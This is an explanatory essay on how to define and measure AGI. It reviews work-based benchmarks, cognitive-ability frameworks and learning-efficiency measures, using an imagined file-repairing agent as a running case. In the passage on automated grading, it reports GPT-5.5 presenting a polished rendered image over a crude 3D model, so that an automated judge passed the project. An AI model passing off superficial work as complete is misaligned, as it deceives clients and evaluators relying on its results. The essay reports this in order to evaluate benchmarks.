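The middle row shows how much depends on one classification decision. Dingel and Neiman ruled out jobs that make up 8.6 percent of employment and 6.3 percent of wages only because working directly with the public was very important in them. An agent might handle some of those jobs by phone or chat, but others require someone to be there in person, so adding them all back is too generous. Doing so would bring the agent to just over half of wages but still less than half of jobs.

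Other choices would lower the estimate. Dingel and Neiman's method classifies 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home. Without teachers, the share of jobs that can be done from home falls by about six percentage points. The method also classifies childcare workers as able to work from home, but the two economists classified them as unable to when they used their own judgment. They call 37 percent an upper bound on what might be feasible.

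The estimate counts only whole jobs, so it leaves out computer work that an agent could take over in some jobs that people can't do entirely from home, such as writing up a nurse's notes. But counting this work may not add much to what the agent could do, because in research that Dingel and Neiman cite, the median worker said only 6 percent of their job was feasible from home.

The share also varies by country. It is below 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey and above 40 percent in Sweden and the United Kingdom. If "most work" meant most work in a particular country, the same agent would be closer to AGI in Sweden than in Mexico.

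Most importantly, the estimate covers what people can do from home. A manager who works from home still has to win over clients and settle quarrels between colleagues, and an agent may be unable to do either, even though she can do both by video call. The 37 percent is therefore a rough upper limit on what an agent without a body could do, and it doesn't measure how much of that work current agents can do.

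### Freelance projects from start to finish

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 projects that people had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers. Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished version. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. In one project, the client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic pictures of it in two kinds of gold.

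Three human judges compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's. They decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the work they had paid for. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. The agent is held to a professional standard, but a tie counts as a pass, so it could in theory score 100 percent without doing better than any of the professionals.

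When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Across all the agents, the judges marked down almost half of the submissions for poor quality and more than a third for being incomplete. In one example, an agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Nearly 18 percent of submissions contained corrupt or unusable files.

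Agents have improved quickly since then. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave a rate of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent. On 240 projects, these rates correspond to 51 and 50 passes, so the two leaders differ by one project.

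Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5 percent, because the testers also improved the harness. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original budget as at most $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety later allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also gave agents up to 24 hours and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and added a second agent to criticize the first one's work before it was handed in. These changes are a reasonable way to find out what agents can do at their best.

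The results also depend on who does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched that of the human judges. But it passed far too many projects by two newer models. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.25 percent, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Only a judge who opened the model would have noticed. Someone who reads that an agent matches professionals should therefore check whether people graded the work.

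The test is hard for an agent that works mainly with text and code, because many of the test's projects involve design, sound or video. The early successes included writing reports, collecting data from websites and writing code for interactive charts. These tasks resemble repairing a sales report much more than designing a ring does. The overall rate may therefore understate how well the file-exploring agent would do at office work, but it is a fairer measure of whether the agent could replace remote workers in general.

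Even a perfect score would not establish that. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires teamwork or contact with the client, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also made sure that each brief contained enough information to complete the project, whereas real clients are often vague. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about the Remote Labor Index and two other tests of digital work. They expect higher scores to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of whole professions.

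Another test, HiL-Bench, covers part of what is missing by measuring whether agents notice that they lack information and ask a suitable question. Scale Labs listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 first, at 79.67, and GPT-6 Astra third, at 65.32. So the best agents are fairly good at this but would still sometimes guess where a careful freelancer would ask.

### Shorter tasks and partial credit

Models did much better on GDPval, an OpenAI test that is also one of the three in Brand and Burnham's review. According to Mazeika and colleagues, models nearly matched humans on certain kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. In the same period, no agent could finish 3 percent of the freelance projects.

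The two results are compatible. A person can be good at writing emails, looking things up and filling in forms but unable to deliver a finished building plan. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GDPval shows how much AI could help workers, but not whether it could complete a project alone. They were promoting a rival test, but their conclusion seems right. It matters for the charter's definition because an agent that is excellent at parts of many jobs may not be able to do any of them on its own.

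A similar gap appears within a single test when the test gives partial credit. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes 122 professional tasks from non-physical industries. One asks the agent to work out legal fees from a billing register. Another, which is quite like the job in the shop's folder, asks it to find out why a payment system is failing by reading the system's logs and settings. A program compares the agent's results with a hidden answer. The "pass rate" counts only fully completed tasks, while the "score" also gives credit for partly finished ones.

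In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, with a pass rate of 45.9 percent, or 56 tasks, and a score of 77.4 percent. If each task it passed earned full marks, the agent averaged a little under 60 percent on the 66 it failed. Partly correct work may be a useful start if a person can finish the job, but it is less useful when the task was to add up legal fees and the total is wrong.

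The two measures can also rank agents differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed slightly more tasks than MiniMax M3.1 Flash, 30.3 percent against 29.5 percent, but MiniMax's score was about ten points higher. An announcement that quotes a percentage without naming the measure therefore leaves out important information. The Agents' Last Exam results don't include a human pass rate, so they can't show whether an agent outperforms humans.

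OSWorld 2.0 tests agents that operate a computer through long sequences of steps. Snorkel AI's listing uses "binary accuracy", which counts each of the 108 workflows as either right or wrong. Claude Opus 5 came first with 44.33 percent at its maximum effort setting but scored 36.89 percent at a lower one, so published results should state the setting as well as the model.

### Why a job needs more than a 50 percent success rate

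METR's time horizon, on which Sequoia based its forecast, combines task difficulty and success rate in one number. The 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Most of the tasks are in software. Sarma and colleagues report that METR put this horizon at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and newer models have longer horizons.

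An agent with a 50 percent horizon of five hours fails at half of the tasks that take people five hours, so it can't be trusted with them. It may finish such a task in minutes. METR also estimates an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter. The odds of success are one to one at a 50 percent success rate and four to one at 80 percent. If an agent's odds halve every time the task gets twice as long, tasks have to be a quarter as long to raise the odds from one to one to four to one. A 50 percent horizon of five hours would then mean an 80 percent horizon of 75 minutes. The rate at which the odds fall is an assumption here, and in practice it has to come from test results.

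Even 80 percent is low for most jobs. A bookkeeper might have 20 tasks a week, each of which has to be right. An agent that succeeds at each task half the time would have about one chance in a million of getting through the week without an error. At 80 percent per task, its chance would be about one in 87, and at 99 percent, about four in five.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are unrelated and that nobody catches them. In real workplaces, people catch many mistakes, and an agent can too if it has a good way to check its work. The shop's folder included such a check, so an agent whose first repair failed could have tried again. If each attempt independently had a 50 percent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97 percent of the time. But many jobs have no such check. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures in their test to agents that couldn't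 verify their own work and fix the mistakes, especially when this required looking at a building or playing a game.

Pass rates are also ambiguous. An agent that passes 46 percent of a set of tasks might always pass the same 46 percent, or it might have a 46 percent chance of passing each task. An employer could make good use of the first agent by giving it only the work it can do, but would need someone to check everything the second one did. Testers have to run each task many times to tell the two apart.

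It is also unclear whether a time horizon is a meaningful measure for paid work in general. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken people, agents did no worse on the longer ones. A skilled professional may quickly transcribe music that an agent cannot, while an agent may write code in minutes that would take a person hours. A long time horizon in software is therefore good evidence of an agent's ability in software, but the charter's definition covers far more kinds of work.

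### Whether paid work measures intelligence

One objection to all of these definitions is that wages depend on markets as well as ability. Washing dishes is economically valuable work in a restaurant, where someone is paid for it, but it earns nothing at home. Prices also change as AI improves. If agents could design logos for almost nothing, logo design would make up a smaller share of the economy, so getting better at it could reduce the agents' share of economically valuable work.

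The Remote Labor Index results show how prices can distort a comparison. When the index launched, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 had completed the same number of projects, for an automation rate of 2.1 percent each. But Claude's completed projects were worth $1,280 in total, almost 50 percent more than Grok's $858.

Adoption causes similar problems. A company may be slow to use a capable agent because of the law, its insurance or its old software. It may also be quick to buy a poor one because its competitors have. The market that testers draw their tasks from is also changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. A sample of freelance work from five years ago may not represent what clients want now.

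The usual reply is that most people mainly want to know how AI will affect work. A government planning for unemployment needs to know which jobs AI can do more than it needs a theory of intelligence. Mazeika and colleagues also argue that the ability to do paid work is some evidence of generality. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the other jobs those people went on to learn. An AI that could do all current remote work would probably have many of people's general mental skills, and could move into new jobs as they appeared.

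They add the condition that the AI must not be overfitted, meaning too closely fitted to the tasks it was trained on. This condition is important to their argument because a company could in principle train a system on thousands of existing jobs, one after another. That system might be able to do most of the work in the economy and still be unable to do a new job.

The objection is strongest against definitions based on revenue, such as the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on. It is weaker against a test like the Remote Labor Index, where judges decide whether the work is good enough and nobody has to buy it. Such a test measures ability at tasks that people have thought worth paying for, which is narrower than intelligence but much more informative than a sales figure.

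### The agent's result under each reading

The file-exploring agent is an invented case, so assume that it does about as well as the best published agents.

If the charter's "most economically valuable work" includes physical jobs, the agent is not AGI, and getting better at handling files would not change that. On Dingel and Neiman's figures, even an agent that mastered every job people can do from home would cover less than half of the work. The agent also fails the survey definition that requires machines to outperform humans at every task, because it cannot wash a dish. It very probably fails the version based on most professions too, although that depends on whether one counts the professions or the people in them.

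If only remote work counts, the dish no longer matters, but the agent still falls well short. The leading agents complete about a fifth of the freelance projects to a professional standard and fewer than half of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam. They would do worse against the very best professionals, the comparison that the strictest remote-work definition requires. Still, the verdict could change soonest if only remote work counts, because the top result on the freelance projects rose more than eightfold in a year.

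The agent does best if it is compared with ordinary adults and a person may supervise it. Most people can't repair a loading program or build a financial model, so the agent might well beat them at most computer tasks. This is a guess, because none of these tests compares agents with the general public. Allowing supervision is also a generous reading of "highly autonomous", and an employer would still need someone who could tell when the agent was wrong.

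## Testing the agent against the range of human mental abilities

Tests of paid work can only sample jobs that exist now. Some researchers instead divide human intelligence into abilities such as memory, reasoning and vision, and test AI on each one separately. A system that matched people on all of them could presumably learn most jobs, including ones that nobody does yet.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency," meaning the breadth of its abilities and how well it performs. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, is a co-author.

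### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which researchers built by giving people many tests and looking for scores that rose and fell together, a method called factor analysis. For example, if people who remember lists of words well also tend to remember stories well, a single ability may explain both. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three layers as a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests given one-on-one have moved toward this theory since the late 1990s.

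Hendrycks and colleagues test ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total score. They count a system as AGI only if it scores 100 percent.

| Ability | An example of what a tester might ask | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete? | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in arithmetic, geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
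| On-the-spot reasoning | Would a shopper know that the chips in a can are moldy? | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a picture of a maze | 0 | 4 |
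| Auditory processing | Do two made-up words rhyme? | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The 10 points for each ability are divided among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction (2 points), understanding what other people know and believe (2) and planning (1). It got 2 of the 4 points for working out a rule from examples and missed the 1 point for adapting to feedback, for a total of 7. In memory retrieval, both models got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently but none of the 4 for avoiding made-up facts. One question used to test for made-up facts is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and a good answer is that he never fought there.

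GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's, and 19 of those points come from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. GPT-4 could not process images or sound. Neither model scored any points on memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues call perhaps the most significant bottleneck.

Testers can choose questions that suit the task and grade the answers by hand. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact test, especially if testers also reword the questions. But two graders may give the same answers different totals, so a difference of a point or two doesn't mean much.

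In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 percent is therefore the score of GPT-5, a 2025 model, and not of current AI. Newer models may have closed some of the gaps, but only new tests would show which ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues call a profile like GPT-5's "jagged", the word Brockman used for the AGI he expected. They warn that developers can mask some weaknesses, for example by using a long context window to make up for poor long-term memory. Newer models still have jagged profiles. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested the teamwork of 18 models, 13 of them released in September or October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall score, 82.2. Models with similar overall scores could have very different strengths and weaknesses.

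### How much a single zero should count

GPT-5's 57 percent is an ordinary average of its scores on ten abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Suppose one system scores 90 percent on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage, while a more even system scores 70 percent on all ten. If the pass mark were 75 percent, the first system would pass with an average of 81 percent, and the second would fail.

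| How the ten scores are combined | Nine 90s and a 0 | Nine 90s and a 10 | Ten 70s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 81 | 82 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 72 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| Minimum | 0 | 10 | 70 |

The uneven system passes by the ordinary average but gets the lowest possible score by every other method. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes it zero. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of 1/score, penalizes low scores even more. If the uneven system's memory score improves from 0 to 10, its average rises by only one point, but its geometric mean rises from 0 to 72, slightly above the even system's, while its harmonic mean is still well below.

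All four methods belong to one family. For scores s1 to s10 and a chosen number p, the formula is:

M(p) = ((s1^p + s2^p + ... + s10^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches −∞. Lower values of p therefore let strengths make up less for weaknesses.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses this family to re-score the results of Hendrycks and colleagues. Its main measure averages M(p) over all p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 percent and GPT-5's from 58 to 24 percent. (The 58 is Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table.) Fourati argues that the ordinary average exaggerates progress because human abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning relies on working memory,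 and learning relies on long-term memory.

This is a reasonable worry, but the new numbers depend heavily on how the calculation treats zeros. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati reports 16 because the calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. If that number were 100 times larger but still tiny, the result would be about 25.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. *A minimal dynamical model* cites a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who is also an author of *A Definition of AGI*. His list counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If *A Definition of AGI* had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 20 percent on that ability and would have had no zeros. Its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 54, while its ordinary average would have risen only from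 57 to 61.

Fourati offers some outside support for the 24 percent figure by noting that it is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test on which two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. But these percentages measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that either is a good measure of generality.

Treating every zero as disqualifying also gives results that no sensible judge would accept. A blind person who scored zero for visual processing would have a general intelligence of zero by both the minimum and the geometric mean, however high the other nine scores were. Being unable to store any new memories seems more serious for a claim of generality, because it affects nearly every long task. A judge should therefore ask what the missing ability prevents the system from doing, which no formula can determine.

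Under the original definition, the choice of formula does not affect whether a system is AGI, because only a system with full marks on all ten abilities can score 100 percent, whichever mean one uses. The choice matters when someone claims that a system is halfway to AGI or proposes a lower pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system with a total of 90 percent and a zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

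### Google DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a different list of ten abilities, which they call faculties. The authors are from Google DeepMind and include Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. Eight of the faculties are building blocks:

- perception, which is taking in and processing information from the senses;
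- generation, which is producing text, speech or actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, which is knowing what one knows and noticing one's mistakes;
- executive functions, such as planning and switching between tasks.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these abilities. The file-exploring agent used many of them to repair the sales report. When it guessed that the program was adding refunds, it used what Burnell and colleagues call abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most likely explanation from observations.

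They propose testing a system in three stages:

1. Give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Testers should keep the tasks secret, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, because AI sometimes fails at these.
2. Give a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools.
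3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system beats, and plot the ten results as a profile.

Testers should also report how uncertain each result is, partly because the same system can give wildly different answers when it repeats a task.

The sample should consist of adults with at least the equivalent of a US high-school education, and should otherwise represent the population. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. A percentile from a human sample would be easier to interpret than a score out of ten.

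So far this is a plan for a test. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Showing that a real system has matched people on all ten faculties would require tests that mostly had not been built as of March 2026.

Burnell and colleagues also don't name a percentile at which a system becomes AGI. They say that a system below the median person on any of the ten faculties is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many. Most people would not meet the second standard. If the ten scores were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. The real share must be higher, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. But even if every pair of scores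 had a correlation of 0.5, and the scores followed a bell curve, the share would be only about one in 11.

### Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from an earlier group at Google DeepMind, proposes rating a system's performance on five levels instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. It separately classifies the system as narrow or general. A general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

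| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | The voice assistant Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The spelling and grammar checker Grammarly | None |
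| 4. Exceptional | At least at the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

AlphaFold reaches the top performance level but does only one thing. ChatGPT was far more general, but in September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated it and similar models only as "Emerging AGI" because they were Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but not at most.

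A general system is rated at a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues set no exact percentage for "most", but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, since people can't do everything either. They think it is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to show that it has, because testers only need to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

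The scale also helps compare other definitions. Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter with Exceptional AGI, while many researchers' definitions are closer to Competent AGI, two levels lower. OpenAI and its critics could therefore agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

The scale is much less detailed about breadth than about performance. It classes a system as either narrow or general, so a program that handles 50 kinds of office work has no obvious place. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) tries to fill this gap with several levels of generality for agents. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreports the scale when it says that Morris and colleagues called current systems Competent narrow AI and denied them any level of AGI. Their table lists ChatGPT under Emerging AGI.

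### Which people the system has to match

Each of the three frameworks compares AI with a different group of people. The file-exploring agent would be better at repairing the loading program than nearly everyone in the sample that Burnell and colleagues propose. Morris and colleagues would compare it only with people who have the relevant skill, in this case programmers, and it might be near the median among them.

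Comparing a system with skilled people prevents it from getting credit for beating people who never learned the subject, but it also creates an odd standard for breadth. Few good lawyers are also good programmers, and very few of either can translate Swedish. If the list of tasks includes many professional skills, a "Competent" AGI would have to match the median lawyer, programmer and translator, which no individual can do. If the list includes only tasks that nearly all adults can do, the standard is much lower. Morris and colleagues leave the choice of tasks open.

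Hendrycks and colleagues set a stricter standard than their definition suggests, and most well-educated adults probably could not meet it. The "well-educated adult" in the definition sounds like one person, and they say they don't want to combine the knowledge of all educated people into something superhuman. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises them for specifying the comparison group precisely. But their sample questions ask about the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and plenty of people with university degrees could not answer all of these. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test, rather than someone with a college degree.

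A company can take advantage of these differences by comparing its product with whichever group makes it look best. Anyone who claims that a system "matches humans" should therefore specify which people took the test, how many there were, and whether they had the relevant skill.

### Movement and touch

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors." They describe kinesthetic ability, which concerns bodily movement, as part of alternative theories such as Howard Gardner's multiple intelligences. Yet McGrew's list of 16 abilities includes kinesthetic and tactile abilities, as well as the speed and control of physical movements, so the theory didn't require Hendrycks and colleagues to leave these out. A few of their questions come close to testing physical skill. One asks which path a zipper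 should follow to close a suitcase, but the system only has to choose the path.

Burnell and colleagues list motor control, including control of a robot, under generation. The same group includes computer control and tool use, so a system might do well at those and badly at moving objects. The researchers don't specify how much each ability should count. They say touch could be very useful for cooking or manufacturing, but they don't break it down into testable abilities because its importance for intelligent behavior is still unclear.

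Morris and colleagues say that physical skill makes a system more general but that AGI doesn't require it. An agent that learned to wash dishes would gain breadth, but it could reach any level on their scale without learning to.

### Whether a map of human abilities fits a machine

All three frameworks draw on what psychologists know about people, and a machine may not be organized in the same way. Factor analysis describes how people differ from one another. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly remember an address from earlier in the day, so a psychologist has little reason to check. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. When scores are this uneven, a judge can infer much less from a good result on one test about the others than they could for a person.

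A test designed for humans can also miss differences between machines. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for holding short pieces of text in working memory. GPT-5 was better at managing long documents, but Hendrycks and colleagues had to record that improvement under reading. Short lists are a good way to tell people apart because people can keep only a few items in mind, but they work poorly for comparing two models that can each take in many pages. Morris and colleagues had already warned that researchers should check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before using the tests to define AGI.

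Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence", so any definition has to start with them. Ignoring psychology has not worked especially well either. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the research on human intelligence, which already had a definition of it.

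The reply is a good reason to use people as the guide to what an AGI should be able to do, but a weaker reason to keep the human grouping of abilities or to give each group equal weight. For example, speed makes up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Without speed, GPT-5 would have scored 60 percent instead of 57, with no change in what it could do.

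AI systems may also have a general factor. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found a strong link between the capabilities of many AI systems and the amount of computing used in their initial training. If models with more training are better at most things, their scores on different tests will tend to rise together, as people's scores do. But this doesn't show that the narrower abilities below the general factor divide up as they do in people.

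Burnell and colleagues take the most cautious position. They judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how it works, and they think some human faculties probably don't matter for machines. They also admit that researchers still need to find out how strengths and weaknesses in each faculty affect how well a system does real work. Until then, a low score is good evidence that a system lacks the full range of human abilities, but much weaker evidence that it will fail at a particular job.

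### The agent under the three frameworks

Under *A Definition of AGI*, the file-exploring agent would lose points because its model takes in and produces only text. It would lose 10 points for vision, 10 for hearing, and 8 for the parts of working memory that involve images or sound. It would also lose 10 for memory storage, unless the tester counted the notes it saves in the folder. If the notes didn't count, its maximum score would be 62 percent. An agent whose model could also handle images and sound might reach 90 percent, but it still would not be AGI. Neither agent would lose points for being unable to do physical tasks.

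The test does not require much independence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition leaves unclear whether a system can pass just by answering prompts. If it can, the agent gets little credit for deciding which files to open and when to run the check, even though those decisions made the repair impressive.

Nobody can yet give the agent a real profile under the framework of Burnell and colleagues, but a rough guess is easy. The agent would probably be far above the median person at writing code and well below it at perception, since it can't see or hear. The perception result is not certain, because Burnell and colleagues say in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. The agent's result for learning would depend on whether the tester required it to retain what it learned after the job. If it fell below the median on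 any faculty, Burnell and colleagues would conclude that it could not match the generality of human intelligence.

The agent does best under the Levels of AGI. It is probably Competent at repairing folders like the shop's, if it performs about as well as the median programmer. To be a Competent AGI, it would have to do this well on most cognitive tasks, but the best agents complete only about a fifth of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects to a professional standard. Emerging AGI is a safer rating, because the agent can attempt a wide range of tasks and Morris and colleagues gave that rating to models with fixed weights. A company could therefore call the agent a kind of AGI without lying, but the ChatGPT of 2023 has the same rating.

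## Testing whether the agent can learn something unfamiliar

Definitions based on a fixed list of jobs or abilities share a weakness, because a company can train a system on the listed items until it does well at them. Some researchers therefore define intelligence by how well a system copes with something it has not met before. The file-exploring agent had never seen the shop's folder, but only some aspects of the folder were unfamiliar. A judge using these definitions has to identify those aspects to decide whether the agent meets them.

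### Reward across every possible environment

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they add up the agent's expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simple environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

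- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses each action from everything it has seen and done so far.
- μ is one environment, which returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions.
- E is the set of all environments that a program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity.
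- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, from 0 to 1.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game with a 3-bit program and a maze with a 5-bit program. (Real programs are much longer.) The game has a weight of 2^(−3), or 1/8, and the maze has a weight of 2^(−5), or 1/32. Agent A earns 0.8 in the game and 0 in the maze. Agent B earns 0.4 in the game and a perfect 1 in the maze.

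- Agent A: 0.8/8 + 0/32 = 0.100
- Agent B: 0.4/8 + 1/32 = 0.081

Agent A wins, although B has the higher average reward, because the simpler environment counts four times as much.

Nobody can calculate the real score. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the more basic problem is calculating K. A tester can find a short program for an environment, but to prove it is the shortest, they would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell which of them will ever finish, so the proof is usually impossible.

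The score also depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure program length. Suppose a second machine has a built-in command for making mazes, so that the maze takes 3 bits and the guessing game takes 5. Agent A's score falls to 0.025 and B's rises to 0.1375, so B now wins easily. Changing machines changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. But a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024, and no machine is obviously the correct one.

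Scoring well on Legg and Hutter's measure does require learning, because no agent could start with a solution for every environment, so it has to work out which one it is in. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the measure emphasizes ability over adaptability and that no system with finite resources could be strong in so many environments. The second objection is less serious because Legg and Hutter proposed a scale rather than a pass mark.

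The weights are a bigger problem for the file-exploring agent. A program that simulated the shop's computer, with its tills, guide file and three months of orders, would be very long, so the folder would have almost no weight. A kitchen with a dirty dish would probably have even less, so an agent that was excellent at both would add almost nothing to its score.

### Skill compared with experience

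François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a measure closer to what people usually mean by a quick learner. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. He argues that skill alone proves little, because a developer can buy it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A simplified version of his formula is:

intelligence = average over the tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

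Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts on a task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalizing is harder when the task differs more from anything the system has practiced. Two agents might both repair the shop's report, one after training on 10,000 similar folders and the other after training on ten. If everything else is equal, they have the same skill, but by Chollet's measure the second is about 1,000 times as intelligent.

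Chollet defines these quantities using the same kind of shortest program as Legg and Hutter, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. But his account suggests a practical experiment, which is to choose tasks that need very little prior knowledge and are new to everyone, then measure how much experience people and machines need to master them.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its unexplained games

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests follow this plan. In the first two versions, a system saw pairs of colored grids and had to work out the rule that turned one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The third version, released in March 2026, uses games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can learn, just as efficiently.

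The player receives no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. For example, it has to discover that one game, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. After each action, an AI model gets only the new grid, as text, and the number of the level it has reached. The test had 135 games at launch. Anyone can play 25 demonstration games, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, withholds others for scoring.

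*ARC-AGI-3* divides the task into exploring, building a model that predicts what will happen next, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. The games are meant to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and simple notions of number and shape. Being able to read or knowing history doesn't help.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report that came out shortly before the launch, predicted that the test would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. It treats the number of actions as the measure of learning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for one level is:

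(human's actions / AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

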